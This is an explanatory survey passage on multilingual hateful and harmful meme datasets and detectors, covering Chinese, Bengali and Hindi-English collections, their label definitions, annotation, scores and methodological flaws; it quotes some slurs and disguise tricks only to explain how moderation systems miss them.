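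The test sets are also very small. Shahroor and colleagues set aside 61 of the 300 memes in each language for testing, so a single meme changes accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. A good score on the Hindi memes shows that a model can handle a Hindi caption on a meme from the English-speaking internet, but not that it would understand a meme made in Lucknow about a local politician.

Parallel memes are still useful for some purposes, such as comparing judgments across countries. If Germans and Indians judge the same 300 memes differently, the difference can't be due to one country having been shown nastier memes. The memes aren't all about America either, as the Cologne one shows. But they include only jokes that English-speaking users made and that can be translated, so wordplay is missing.

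Researchers can easily lose track of which memes are native. Wang and colleagues set out to test models on locally created memes in six languages, and criticise Multi3Hate for its English origins. Yet they credit their German set, which has only 179 memes, to the Multi3Hate paper, so their German results probably concern translated memes, unlike their results for Arabic or Bengali.

### Did a common benchmark need to be English?

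The main strength of the Hateful Memes Challenge is that it gave researchers a common test. Kiela and colleagues complained in 2020 that researchers tended to make their own datasets, so nobody could tell whether a new method was better or had just been tested on easier memes. Their benchmark largely solved this problem. Xu and colleagues could compare their method with nine earlier ones, and the rise from 69.5% to 83.5% would be hard to see if every team had used its own memes.

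These comparisons are inexact, however. *MemeTAG* (2026) notes that the challenge has two official test sets, "seen" and "unseen", and reports results on the "seen" one. Shahroor and colleagues used 2,000 test memes, twice as many as in the original test set, so they must have used the "unseen" one. The accuracies that Xu and colleagues measured are all multiples of 0.1%, which is consistent with the original 1,000 memes. Results from different test sets don't belong in the same ranking. The problem with Harm-P is worse because many of its memes appear in both the training and the test data, according to *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), so a model can score well by memorizing them.

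Even a fair ranking on one benchmark may not hold on another. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the method M2KE outscores U-CoT+ on the Hateful Memes Challenge, 75.8% to 72.5%, but trails it on MAMI, 75.9% to 79.9%. The smaller version of their own model beats another method, ALARM, by more than four points on the challenge but trails it by more than two on MAMI. Since the order changes between two English benchmarks, there's little reason to expect it to hold for memes in Bengali or Arabic.

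Researchers could compare methods because they shared a benchmark, and they could have shared one with native memes in several languages. The labelling wouldn't have to be expensive, since Kmainasi and colleagues paid about $4,000 to have 5,000 Arabic memes labelled.

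## What do Chinese meme datasets label that English ones leave out?

The ToxiCN MM collection alone has 12,000 labelled native Chinese memes, about twice the *MemeLens* inventory's total for Chinese. Its label is "harmful" rather than "hateful", and nearly three quarters of its harmful memes are rude jokes, sexual hints and expressions of despair that attack no particular person or group. A high score on ToxiCN MM is therefore weak evidence that a model recognises hate in Chinese.

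### Twelve thousand memes from Weibo and Tieba

Lu, Xu and colleagues presented the dataset in *Towards Comprehensive Detection of Chinese Harmful Memes* at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. They collected about 14,000 memes from Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter, and Baidu Tieba, a large set of topic forums. They began with a random crawl, then searched for sensitive topics such as gender and region, and for memes that expressed negative feelings. After removing duplicates, illegible images and memes without meaningful Chinese text, they had 12,000 left.

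Because of these searches, the dataset can't show how common each kind of meme is on Chinese platforms. The platforms' own filters also affected what the team could find. Memes with fake news, for example, were extremely scarce.

Ten annotators, five men and five women, labelled the memes. The researchers had tested their knowledge of Chinese meme culture with a questionnaire and trained them in three rounds of 100 memes, during which their accuracy against the researchers' own labels rose from 63% to 78%. At least three annotators labelled each meme, and the majority decided its label. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.62 on whether a meme was harmful, 0.73 on the type of harm, and 0.86 on whether the harm came from the text, the picture or both. The annotators disagreed most about whether a meme was harmful, mainly because some thought a joke was too mild to count.

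They found 3,827 harmful memes (32%) and sorted them into four types.

| Type | What it covers | Example | Memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted harm | Disgust, prejudice or stereotypes about a person or group | A sexist joke based on the difference in height between a man and a woman | 1,016 |
| General offence | Sarcasm or rudeness without a specific target | Toy dogs with the caption "which vegetable dog are you?" | 1,498 |
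| Sexual innuendo | Sexual hints, without sexism or sexual assault | A caption that alludes to sex as "shy things" | 914 |
| Dispirited culture | Despair or contempt for oneself | The speaker compares themselves to garbage | 399 |

"Vegetable dog" is slang for someone incompetent, since "vegetable" can mean "unskilled" on the Chinese internet. The toys in the picture are green and cute, so a viewer who doesn't know the slang will think the meme is harmless.

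Even the targeted memes differ from those in the Hateful Memes Challenge, which most often attack people for their race or religion. In ToxiCN MM, 41% of the targeted memes are about gender and 17% about region, while race accounts for 3% and religion has no category. Some of this contrast comes from searching specifically for memes about gender and region. Still, training on the English benchmark exposes a model to plenty of hostility towards Muslims and probably very little towards people from a particular part of China.

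Few of the harmful memes would count as hateful under the English benchmark's definition. Of the harmful memes, 499 (13%) target gender, race, health or LGBTQ+ people. The share rises to 22% if we add every meme about region or people's bodies and every meme whose target is listed as "others".

### Harm without a target group

Lu and colleagues deliberately did not require a harmful meme to have a target. Their definition covers memes that could harm "society as a whole", including by reinforcing negative values. They considered the usual definition too narrow for the Chinese internet, where many memes they regard as damaging have no specific target. Drawing mostly on Chinese research in psychology and communication, they argue that general offence makes online life more aggressive and is bad for children, that sexual innuendo can amount to harassment, and that dispirited memes can deepen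 depression and isolation.

Someone who posts "I am garbage" attacks nobody else, so this is arguably different from hate. The same research group labelled hate separately in an earlier dataset of Chinese text posts. According to Lu's *ToxiCN Family*, annotators first decided whether a post was toxic, and then whether it was hate against a protected group or general offence. The meme dataset has no label for hate. Its closest label, targeted harm, also includes mockery of individuals and occupations.

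It's also debatable whether some of the dispirited memes are harmful. In one, the speaker compares themselves to a little mouse because life is hard, and the picture shows a man gently holding a small rodent. GPT-4 described this as a self-deprecating joke about hardship and called it harmless. Lu and colleagues count the answer as an error and think the gentle picture misled the model. But GPT-4 explained the joke correctly, and many people would agree that the meme is harmless. A model that misses such memes may just be applying a different definition of harm.

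A platform may still want to detect such memes, for example to remove sexual jokes from a forum for teenagers or to offer help to someone who keeps posting about despair. These responses differ from removing hate, so the platform would need to know which type of meme it had found. ToxiCN MM labels the types, and researchers who want to study hate can start from the targeted memes.

Scores differ widely between the types, which the combined score doesn't show. When Lu and colleagues asked models to name the type, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.24 on targeted harm and 0.56 on sexual innuendo. Their own best detector had 0.52 on targeted harm and 0.77 on general offence. Calling a targeted meme "general offence" counts as an error, so these figures don't show how many targeted memes the models classified as harmless. Targeted memes are probably harder to recognise as harmful, because in 57% of them the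 harm comes only from the combination of picture and text, while 83% of the generally offensive memes have text that is harmful by itself.

Some Chinese datasets do have a target group. In *CUET_Ignite@LT-EDI-2025*, Rahman, Uddin and colleagues (2025) used 1,700 Chinese memes, 500 of them misogynistic. They fine-tuned a combination of two older models, one for pictures and one for Chinese text, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.91. The combined model missed 17 of the 104 misogynistic test memes. The result shows that Chinese memes are not uniformly hard for software, but it doesn't prove that a narrower label is easier to learn, because the memes were different too.

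Papers often report results on ToxiCN MM alongside results on hate datasets. *KID* (2026), for instance, tests a detector on ToxiCN MM, the Hateful Memes Challenge and a Bengali dataset of abusive memes. If a model does worse on the Chinese memes, the reason could be the language, the culture or ToxiCN MM's broader label.

*MemeMind* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and applies a single broad label, "harmful", to both Chinese and English memes. Its 43,223 memes come from social media and five existing datasets, including ToxiCN MM and the Hateful Memes Challenge. Its standard draws on the rules of large platforms and on guidelines from UNESCO, the OECD and China's internet regulator. It has five overlapping categories: discrimination, offence, violence, vulgarity and dissatisfaction. Only 8% of the harmful memes are discriminatory, while 36% express dissatisfaction, defined as hostile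 satire or mockery that goes beyond reasonable criticism. The definition exempts legitimate opinions, but someone still has to decide where reasonable criticism ends, and a strict censor and a newspaper cartoonist would disagree about that.

When Gu and colleagues relabelled the older memes by this standard, they changed about 37% of the labels from the Hateful Memes Challenge and only 2% of those from ToxiCN MM. Their definition of harm is evidently much closer to the one used in the earlier Chinese dataset than to the English benchmark's definition of hate.

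GPT-4o drafted the *MemeMind* labels, and two other models checked them. The models agreed on 89% of the memes, but human experts found errors in 16% of those labels. The experts corrected the errors and labelled the memes on which the models disagreed.

In the 2026 version of the study, GPT-5.5 reached a precision of 87% and a recall of 57% on *MemeMind* without fine-tuning. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus reached 92% and 51%. Both models were usually right when they flagged a meme, but they missed more than two in five harmful ones. A small model fine-tuned on the dataset reached a precision of 84% and a recall of 88%. Fine-tuning teaches a model what the annotators counted as harmful as well as what the memes mean, so the gap in recall doesn't show how much the larger models failed to understand.

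### Asking a model for background

The meaning of "vegetable dog" is a piece of knowledge that one can write down and hand to a detector. Lu and colleagues built a detector on this idea, called Multimodal Knowledge Enhancement (MKE). It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 gets the meme's text and explains its meaning, with instructions to consider the characteristics of the Chinese language.
2. A model that accepts images describes the picture, with instructions to consider Chinese culture.
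3. A text encoder turns the meme's text and both sets of notes into numbers, and an image encoder does the same with the picture.
4. The detector uses the notes to adjust the numbers for the text, adds those for the picture, and passes everything to a small classifier, which gives the probability that the meme is harmful.

The adjustment uses a technique called cross-attention. With S for the numbers that represent the meme's text, K for those that represent a set of notes, and d for how many numbers there are, it computes

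S′ = softmax(S Kᵀ / √d) S

The product of S and K measures how strongly parts of the text relate to parts of the notes. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the detector applies the weights to the text. It does this once with each set of notes, then averages the two results with the original S. In this formula, the notes only change how much weight each part of the text gets, so none of their content reaches the classifier directly. Training changes the detector but not the models that write the notes.

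Lu and colleagues added MKE to two fine-tuned detectors. One was CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and the other combined a text model (RoBERTa) with an image model (ViT). These were the macro-F1 scores in 2024:

| Detector | Harmful or not | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa and ViT | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa and ViT with MKE | 0.79 | 0.62 |
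| CLIP | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| CLIP with MKE | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The notes raised the score for "harmful or not" by less than one point out of 100, and the score for the type of harm by about three. RoBERTa alone, without any picture, had already reached 0.76 on "harmful or not", so the pictures didn't add much either.

The method was limited by what GPT-4 knew. One meme shows a banana with a dog's head and the caption "dog-banana". In Chinese this sounds like "dog's bark", and the meme rudely dismisses what somebody has said. GPT-4's note suggested that the phrase might be slang and might jokingly describe a mix of a dog and a banana. Every detector the team tried on this meme, including their own, judged it harmless.

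Chen, Wen and Zuo (2025), in *Towards Detecting Chinese Harmful Memes with Fine-Grained Explanatory Augmentation*, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B write more structured notes on a meme's cultural background, its metaphor, the harm it could do and whom it attacks. Their detector, FG-E2HMD, gives the classifier this explanation along with the meme. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.834 on ToxiCN MM, about three points above CLIP with MKE. The comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues tested on 10% of the dataset and copied the older score from Lu and colleagues, who had tested on 20%.

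The score fell to 0.753 without the explanation. It was 0.806 when the model still wrote an explanation but the prompt no longer mentioned Chinese culture. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having an explanation, and a smaller part from mentioning Chinese culture in the prompt. The detector scored only 0.746 on newly collected memes, and further training on such memes raised this to 0.808. Chen and colleagues warn that new slang appears every day and that a model's knowledge will lag behind.

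### One explanation for each side

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates*, tried to address both missing knowledge and differences in judgement. Their dataset, Ex-ToxiCN-MM, pairs each of its 7,042 memes with two short explanations written by people. In the first, the annotator assumed the creator meant no harm and gave the most plausible innocent meaning. In the second, the annotator took the part of a critic who knows Chinese internet culture and explained how the meme does harm. A second annotator edited both.

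In one meme, young people expect before graduation to become a Gyarados, a powerful Pokémon, but afterwards they are "salted fish", slang for people who have achieved nothing. Graduates may just be laughing at themselves, but the meme could also confirm a depressed graduate's belief that they have failed. Both readings are reasonable, and a single label of "harmful" or "harmless" leaves one of them out.

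The dataset contains 3,735 harmful memes and 3,307 harmless ones. According to the paper's text, general offence is the largest harmful category, but its table lists 1,367 memes with sexual innuendo and 1,078 with general offence. Swapping those two headings would make the table match the text. The table's four types also add up to 4,374, which is 639 more than the number of harmful memes. The figures for dispirited culture in the training and test sets repeat figures from other columns, so they look like a copying mistake. If each meme has only one type, about 400 should be dispirited, almost the same number as in ToxiCN MM. That correction would not change which category is largest. Targeted harm accounts for 889 memes, or 24% of the harmful ones.

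To use the explanations, the team built a system called RIKE. It first searches a collection of 2,870 slang terms, insults and cultural references, and a language model discards results that don't seem relevant. The detector then receives the meme, the background and both explanations, decides which explanation is more plausible, and gives a reason. The team tested each part separately. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were:

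| What the model gets | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meme only | 58% | 91% | 24% |
| Both explanations | 64% | 81% | 43% |
| Both explanations and background | 70% | 83% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning, the meme only | 87% | 95% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning and both explanations | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, both explanations and background | 96% | 95% | 97% |

The background raised accuracy by about six points before fine-tuning but hardly at all afterward, perhaps because the explanations and training examples already supplied most of what the model needed.

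A model can raise its recall without getting better at telling harmful memes from harmless ones. Given both explanations, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B flagged far more memes of both kinds. Its recall rose from 36% to 77%, but its precision fell from 67% to 57% and its accuracy stayed at 57%.

The 96% should also be treated with some caution. The paper describes language models that generate both sides of the debate, but its formulas use the same symbols for these explanations as for the ones people wrote, and it never clearly states who wrote the explanations for the test memes. If people did, their explanations may have given away the answer. Reviewers rated how persuasive the explanations were on a scale of 1 to 5. For harmful memes, the harmful reading scored 4.79 and the innocent one 3.92. For harmless memes, the innocent reading scored 4.71 and the harmful one 3.27. A model could then do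 well by picking the more persuasive explanation, which would not help with a new meme that nobody has explained.

The system still got some memes wrong. One caption says that only children make choices, while "we adults" toil like cattle and horses. The system retrieved the right meaning of the idiom but judged the meme harmless. The meme is labelled harmful on the grounds that it spreads helplessness and could lower morale. As with the mouse, the model had the knowledge it needed but judged the meme differently.

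### Puns that translation loses

Several of the hardest Chinese memes swap characters that sound alike, so the caption has one meaning in writing and another when read aloud. *PUNMEMECN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) collects 653 memes that use such a pun or a word with two meanings, along with 1,306 similar memes without puns.

One Chinese meme shows a burger with a drop of sweat on its face and the caption 吃堡了撑的, roughly "stuffed from eating burger". The characters 堡 ("burger") and 饱 ("full") are both pronounced *bǎo*. With 饱, the caption is a common phrase for people who make trouble because they have eaten too much and have nothing better to do. Another meme shows a steamed fish and the words 蒸多鱼 (*zhēng duō yú*), which sound like 真多余 (*zhēn duō yú*), "truly unnecessary". A translator has to choose between "steamed fish", which loses the insult, and "truly unnecessary", which leaves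 the fish unexplained.

The same trick can hide a slur. Lu's project page lists ways Chinese users disguise abuse in text posts. They replace the character for "barbarian" in an insult for southerners with one that sounds similar, and they shorten the word for "homosexual" to its initials, *txl*. Some disguises depend on the shape of a character instead of its sound. The character 默 means "silence", but racists use it as a slur for Black people because it consists of 黑 ("black") and 犬 ("dog"). Even if OCR software reads 默 correctly and a translation program correctly renders it as "silence", the translation loses the slur.

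Models from 2024 handled the puns badly. When Xu, Yuan and colleagues asked them whether a meme contained a pun, GPT-4o recognised nearly all of the puns, but only because it answered yes too often. It correctly rejected just 38% of the memes without a pun, even when given the caption as text. The best model, InternVL-2.5-78B, had an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.95 for people. Another task was to identify whom a pun was about (the speaker, someone else or both) and whether it was positive, neutral or negative. GPT-4o got both right for 41% of the memes, and people did for 87%. This matters for moderation because the same joke can be self-mockery or an insult.

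The models could identify how the characters sound. GPT-4o correctly converted 99% of the captions into pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. Yet adding the pinyin to the prompt generally didn't help. Asking the stronger models to reason step by step did, although they still had trouble with homophones. GPT-4o identified the steamed fish as a pun, but gave the hidden phrase as "fighting over fish" instead of the one a Chinese speaker would hear. *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (2025) likewise found that language models could explain some Chinese internet memes but did much worse on those with cultural or linguistic subtleties.

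A model can also label a meme correctly while misinterpreting its pun. One meme in the study by Chen and colleagues uses "skr", a word that a Chinese rap show made popular as praise. Here it stands for the similar-sounding *shì ge* ("is a"), so the caption reads "you are an ugly thing". FG-E2HMD wrongly explained "skr" as mockery but still labelled the meme correctly because the caption explicitly includes "ugly thing".

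Xu, Yuan and colleagues also tested how well puns hide harm. They picked 200 harmful memes with puns and 300 without from their collection, using the definition from ToxiCN MM, and added harmful memes from ToxiCN MM itself. Since all of these memes are harmful, the figures show recall:

| Detector | ToxiCN MM | New memes without puns | New memes with puns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 91% | 66% |
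| GPT-4o | 78% | 66% | 38% |
| CLIP with MKE | 66% | 64% | 54% |
| HateCLIPper-RGCL | 67% | 61% | 44% |

All four detectors missed more of the memes with puns, and GPT-4o missed most of them. Claude caught the most in every column, but the test included no harmless memes, so it can't show how many false alarms Claude would have raised. The puns may not explain the whole drop. Telling someone that they are "truly unnecessary" is a fairly mild insult, and a detector could recognize the pun and still not flag the meme.

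## What do the Bengali, Hindi-English and other South Asian datasets show?

Many people in South Asia type Hindi or Bengali in Latin letters and mix in English words. This unintentionally makes their captions as hard for software to process as those of Chinese users who swap characters, usually for a joke or to hide an insult. Researchers in South Asia have collected tens of thousands of native memes, but many of the labels mark rudeness, sentiment or mockery of celebrities rather than hate, and the published scores often average over several of these categories.

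### Hindi in Latin letters

*Hate Me Not* (Rajput, Rai and colleagues, 2022) gives the harmless example "ye bahut swaad hai", Hindi for "this is very tasty". Hindi normally uses the Devanagari script, but this sentence is transliterated into Latin letters. There is no standard spelling, so people write the word for "tasty" as "swaad", "swad" or "svaad".

A program trained on Hindi in Devanagari script may not recognise any of these words. A program built for English will recognise the letters but not the words, and may split "swaad" into fragments unrelated to food. Translating word by word gives "this very tasty is". A list of known words that includes "swaad" will miss "svaad", and a list of slurs would likewise miss every new spelling.

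Mixing in English makes the task harder, because the program also has to work out which language each word belongs to. One meme that Rajput and colleagues collected begins "Kisne kaha ki main pogo dekhta hun", or "Who said that I watch Pogo" (a children's television channel). "Main" looks English, but here it is Hindi for "I".

Research teams have converted meme text between scripts in both directions. Rajput and colleagues changed Devanagari into Latin letters, then used a dictionary to replace the Hindi words with English ones. In *SAViOR*, Tewari, Chanda and colleagues changed Latin letters into the native script, but they still traced many of their errors to abusive slang in Latin letters that their model could not interpret.

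Even a correctly spelled English word can have a local meaning. Another caption from Rajput and colleagues says, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that it's good there is no "reservation" in Indian beauty contests. In India, the word also refers to the system of quotas that sets aside university places and government jobs for disadvantaged castes and some other groups. The joke seems to be that people from these groups are too ugly to win without a quota. Annotators labelled the meme hate-inducing, but a model that interprets "reservation" only as a booking would have no basis for that label.

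### Three Bengali datasets

Bengali, or Bangla, has more than 200 million speakers, mostly in Bangladesh and India. Three datasets have shaped most of the work on Bengali memes:

| | MUTE | BanglaAbuseMeme | BHM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Memes | 4,158 | 4,043 | 7,148 |
| Main label | Hateful | Abusive | Hateful |
| Share with that label | 38% | 37% | 37% |
| Agreement on it (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
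| Code-mixed captions | Included | Excluded | Included |
| Other labels | None | Vulgarity, sarcasm, sentiment, target | Target |

Hossain, Sharif and Hoque (2022) built *MUTE* from real memes on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. An earlier Bengali dataset had consisted of hateful sentences that researchers pasted onto pictures. The MUTE team searched for general terms such as "Bangla Funny Memes" and typed every caption by hand because they had no reliable OCR for Bengali. Graduate students labelled the memes, and a professor overruled them on 330 of them (8%). In about two thirds of these cases, the students had called the meme hateful and the professor disagreed.

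In MUTE's training set, 71% of the memes with code-mixed captions are hateful, compared with 32% of the rest. A detector can therefore do better than chance by treating English words in a Bengali caption as a sign of hate. It would then tend to flag people for mixing the two languages. The benign confounders in the Hateful Memes Challenge penalise shortcuts of this kind, but MUTE has none.

The best MUTE detector used both picture and caption and missed 38% of the hateful test memes. The best picture-only model missed 44% and the best caption-only model 54%. Hossain and colleagues blame some of the errors on words that appear in several written forms.

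Das and Mukherjee (2023) built *BanglaAbuseMeme* by searching the web for 69 offensive Bengali terms and the names of often-attacked groups, and by collecting memes from Facebook and Instagram pages. Because these search terms favor abusive memes, the dataset's share of abusive memes doesn't measure how common abuse is on Bengali social media.

The vocabulary is very different from the American benchmark's. "Bangal", "Ghoti" and "Hindu" are among the ten most frequent words in the abusive memes. Bangals are Bengalis with roots in the east, now Bangladesh, and Ghotis are those from the west, now in India. The two groups have teased each other for generations, so a model has to distinguish teasing from abuse. The abusive memes also contain the slurs "Malaun", for Bengali Hindus, and "Kangladeshi", which changes one letter of "Bangladeshi" to evoke the Bengali word for a pauper.

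Women appear more often in the abusive memes, where face-recognition software classed 42% of the faces as female, compared with 27% in the other memes. Das and Mukherjee suggest that women are very frequent victims of abuse. That may well be true, although a face in a meme doesn't always belong to the person under attack.

Das and Mukherjee's best detector, based on CLIP, had a macro-F1 of 0.71. It caught 69% of the abusive memes, and 61% of the memes it flagged were abusive. It tended to fail when the abuse was implicit. In zero-shot tests, where the detector had no training examples for the kind of target being tested, it caught 68% of the abuse about religion but only 29% for gender and 25% for individuals. A detector trained on abuse of some kinds of target may therefore miss most abuse of others.

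### What counts as hate in BHM

Hossain, Sharif and colleagues (2024) introduced the Bengali Hateful Memes (BHM) dataset in *Deciphering Hate*. They labeled whether each meme was hateful and sorted the targets of hateful memes into four classes.

| Target | What it covers | Share of hateful memes |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | A particular person, such as an actor, politician or cricketer | 77% |
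| Community | People with a shared belief, culture or allegiance | 12% |
| Organisation | A company, institution or political party | 8% |
| Society | The people of a place, such as all Indians | 4% |

The dataset's definition of hate is much wider than the one in the Hateful Memes Challenge. It covers mockery of any "entity" for, among other things, its political or organisational status. One example of hate depicts the phone company Grameenphone as a robber, and another mocks Muslims for having many children. Only the second would be hateful under the Challenge's definition. Even the fans of a particular cricketer can count as a community.

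Three quarters of the hateful memes in BHM target individuals, and the dataset's definition of hate also lets annotators count attacks on a person's fame or status. An attack on an individual can be hateful in the narrower sense too, for example if it mocks an actress for being a woman. But a good overall score on BHM may mainly show that a detector recognises insults against Bangladeshi celebrities and politicians.

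In another respect, the definition is narrow, because it requires that a meme "explicitly intends" to denigrate or mock. Taken literally, this would exclude coded hate. The annotators evidently didn't apply it that strictly, since the dataset includes subtle memes. One has a caption about marrying a girl from Noakhali, a district in Bangladesh, and relies on viewers knowing what people say about Noakhali.

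Annotators agreed less on the target (kappa of 0.63) than on whether a meme was hateful (0.79), and least on the "society" class (0.57). *Detecting Hate and Inflammatory Content in Bengali Memes* (Ullah, Islam and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent dataset that covers inflammatory memes as well as hateful ones.

### DORA and its rivals

Hossain and colleagues also built a detector, DORA, which works in four steps:

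1. The image encoder from CLIP turns the picture into numbers, V.
2. XGLM, a language model trained on many languages, does the same with the caption, giving T.
3. An attention mechanism measures how strongly parts of the picture relate to parts of the caption, and produces a weighted version of each.
4. A final layer receives both weighted versions together with the original V and T, and gives the probability of each label.

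With d for the length of each list of numbers, the usual form of the attention step is

W = softmax(V Tᵀ / √d)

and the two weighted versions are W V and W T. The formula resembles the one in the Chinese detector MKE, but here content from both inputs reaches the final layer.

These were the results on the 711 test memes. Weighted F1 averages the two classes' F1 scores in proportion to class size, so the larger class counts for more than it does in macro-F1.

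| Detector | What it uses | Weighted F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla-BERT | Caption | 0.644 | 66% |
| ConvNeXT | Picture | 0.665 | 70% |
| MMBT | Both | 0.587 | 65% |
| CLIP | Both | 0.600 | 61% |
| ALBEF | Both | 0.670 | 68% |
| DORA | Both | 0.718 | 72% |

This table compares model designs and doesn't show how well a detector trained on English memes would work in Bengali. MMBT, CLIP and ALBEF are general models for pictures and text, which researchers had developed and tested mainly in English. Hossain and colleagues trained all three further on Bengali memes before testing them. The table doesn't include detectors made specifically for English memes, such as MOMENTA by Pramanick and colleagues. Hossain and colleagues could not rebuild these detectors because some of the components don't exist for Bengali.

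Even as a comparison of designs, it is imperfect, because CLIP and ALBEF were trained mostly on English captions, while XGLM was trained on many languages. That difference doesn't seem to explain all of DORA's lead, though. When Hossain and colleagues removed the two weighted versions but kept both encoders, the score fell to 0.665, about the same as ALBEF's.

The lead is also small. DORA classified about 14 more memes correctly than ConvNeXT, which doesn't process the caption. A program that never flagged anything would be 63% accurate on this test set.

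DORA did much worse at identifying the target. Its weighted F1 on this task was 0.72, but its macro-F1 was 0.45, because it was good at recognising attacks on individuals and bad at recognising nearly all others. It correctly identified 4 of the 37 attacks on communities and 1 of the 9 on societies, the classes closest to hate in the usual sense. This task included only memes already labelled hateful, so these errors do not necessarily mean that DORA would classify the memes as harmless.

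### Merging two datasets

One reason for the poor results could be that DORA was trained on few such memes, with only 85 examples for societies. Tanvir and Alam (2026) tried to fix this in *Retrieval Augmented Enhanced Dual Co-Attention Framework for Target Aware Multimodal Bengali Hateful Meme Detection*. They added 2,233 memes from MIMOSA, a Bengali dataset about aggression, which brought the total to 9,342.

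MIMOSA has no label for hate, so Tanvir and Alam converted its labels into hate labels. Political aggression became hate against an organisation, aggression about gender became hate against an individual, and religious aggression became hate against a community. They checked a random sample by hand.

This translation is rough. An aggressive meme about a politician should count as an attack on an individual under BHM's own definition, and a sexist joke about all women doesn't attack an individual. Tanvir and Alam also write that some non-aggressive memes joined the "not hateful" class, but that class has 4,485 memes both before and after the merger, so all 2,233 new memes must have gone into the hateful class. Fifteen of them ended up in the "society" class, although no MIMOSA label corresponds to it.

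As a result, 46% of the hateful memes come from MIMOSA and none of the harmless ones do. If the two collections differ in style, image quality or subject, a detector can use those differences to recognise hateful memes. This shortcut would also raise its test score, since the test set has the same mixture. Scores did rise after the merger, even for simple models. Caption-only models had weighted F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.64 on BHM and macro-F1 scores of 0.73 or 0.74 on the merged data. Some of the rise may come from larger models, more examples and a better balance between the classes, but the shortcut could also have contributed.

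Tanvir and Alam kept DORA's basic design for their detector, xDORA, and tested newer encoders. The best version had a macro-F1 of 0.78 for classifying memes as hateful or not, compared with 0.76 for the original DORA on the same data. LLaVA-1.6, a general vision-language model that they did not train on these memes, scored 0.54.

They then added retrieval. The system looks up the training memes most similar to the new one and takes a vote on their labels, in which closer memes count for more. It combines this vote with xDORA's own estimate:

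final probability = 0.6 × xDORA's estimate + 0.4 × the neighbours' vote

Suppose that xDORA gives a meme a 45% probability of being hateful, too low to flag it, but the neighbours' vote is 80%. The final probability is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.80, or 59%, so the system flags the meme. Unlike the Chinese system RIKE, which looked up the meaning of slang, this system retrieves only labelled memes. That can help with a joke that resembles an earlier one, but it can't explain a new reference.

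Retrieval raised the macro-F1 from 0.78 to 0.79 for hate and from 0.71 to 0.74 for the target. Both gains are within the margins of error that Tanvir and Alam report. The F1 scores for each target show where the second gain came from:

| Target | DORA on BHM | xDORA on merged data | With retrieval | Merged test memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 254 |
| Organisation | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 99 |
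| Community | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 122 |
| Society | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 11 |

Nearly all of the gain from retrieval came from the "society" class, which has 11 test memes. With retrieval, the detector recognised seven of them instead of six and raised fewer false alarms. This difference is too small to show that retrieval helps with rare targets. Attacks on whole societies remained the hardest class to detect.

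The DORA and xDORA columns use different test memes, so the larger jump for communities is not a like-for-like comparison. Three quarters of the community memes in the merged data come from MIMOSA's religious category. The detector may have learned to recognise memes about religion, which is easier than recognising contempt for any community.

Some of the labels are also questionable. One test meme, written half in English and half in Bengali, says that nobody should feel dumb because some people ask others to show them their essays in the exam hall. The dataset labels this as hate against a community. Another caption, "Take me to somewhere expensive", appears with the name of BRAC University and is labelled as hate against an organisation. A model that classified both as harmless would be marked wrong, though most people would probably call them harmless too.

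### Hate, offence or sentiment?

*Memotion 3*, the largest of the Hindi-English datasets, has no label for hate. Mishra, Suryavardan and colleagues (2023) describe it as a collection of 10,000 memes from Reddit and Google Images, though the sizes they give for its three parts add up to 11,500. Annotators judged whether the creator meant each meme to be positive, neutral or negative, and how funny, sarcastic, offensive and motivational they found it themselves.

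Of the four emotion labels, offence is the closest to hate, and the first detector that Mishra and colleagues trained did worst on it. Its weighted F1 was 0.49 on offence, compared with 0.85 on humour and 0.91 on motivation, and those two high scores raised its average across the four labels to 0.75. Hardly any memes are motivational, so a model can score well on that label by almost always predicting no.

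The Indian Political Memes dataset, the source of the "reservation" joke, has a hate label. Rajput and colleagues searched Google for the names of Indian politicians, activists, journalists and political events, and had three people label 1,218 memes. Of these, 427 were labeled hate-inducing, 452 satirical and 339 harmless. Annotators could call a meme hate-inducing only if it contained a sexist or racial attack on a minority, a demeaning stereotype or a hateful hashtag, so a rude word alone was not enough.

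The separate label for satire is useful because much of the mockery in these memes is ordinary politics. Under BHM's definition, a meme that ridicules a politician can count as hateful, while here it would usually be labeled satirical. A model trained on one dataset would have to separate hate from satire somewhat differently to do well on the other.

The dataset's 1,218 memes are too few to train a strong detector, and the early scores are unreliable. Rajput and colleagues report precision of 0.58, recall of 0.53 and F1 of 0.60 for a model that used only captions. F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

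Other collections measure something narrower or simply different. MIMIC labels misogyny in Hindi-English memes, which is one kind of hate. In their *Overview of the HASOC Track at FIRE 2025*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues list several more:

| Dataset | Language | Memes | What the labels measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoffMeme | Hindi | 7,500 | Offence and emotions |
| Pol_Off_Meme | Hindi and English | 7,500 | Offence, emotions and whether the meme is political |
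| MultiBully | Hindi and English | 5,854 | Bullying, sentiment, emotions and harm |
| TamilMemes | Tamil | 2,969 | Trolling |

TamilMemes labels trolling, which can mean anything from teasing a film star to abusing a minority, so it can't show how well a model recognises hate in Tamil. For Malayalam, Tewari and colleagues mention a 2021 task on offensive social media posts, which also covered Tamil and Kannada, but it used code-mixed text without pictures. A task dedicated to Nepali memes followed in 2026.

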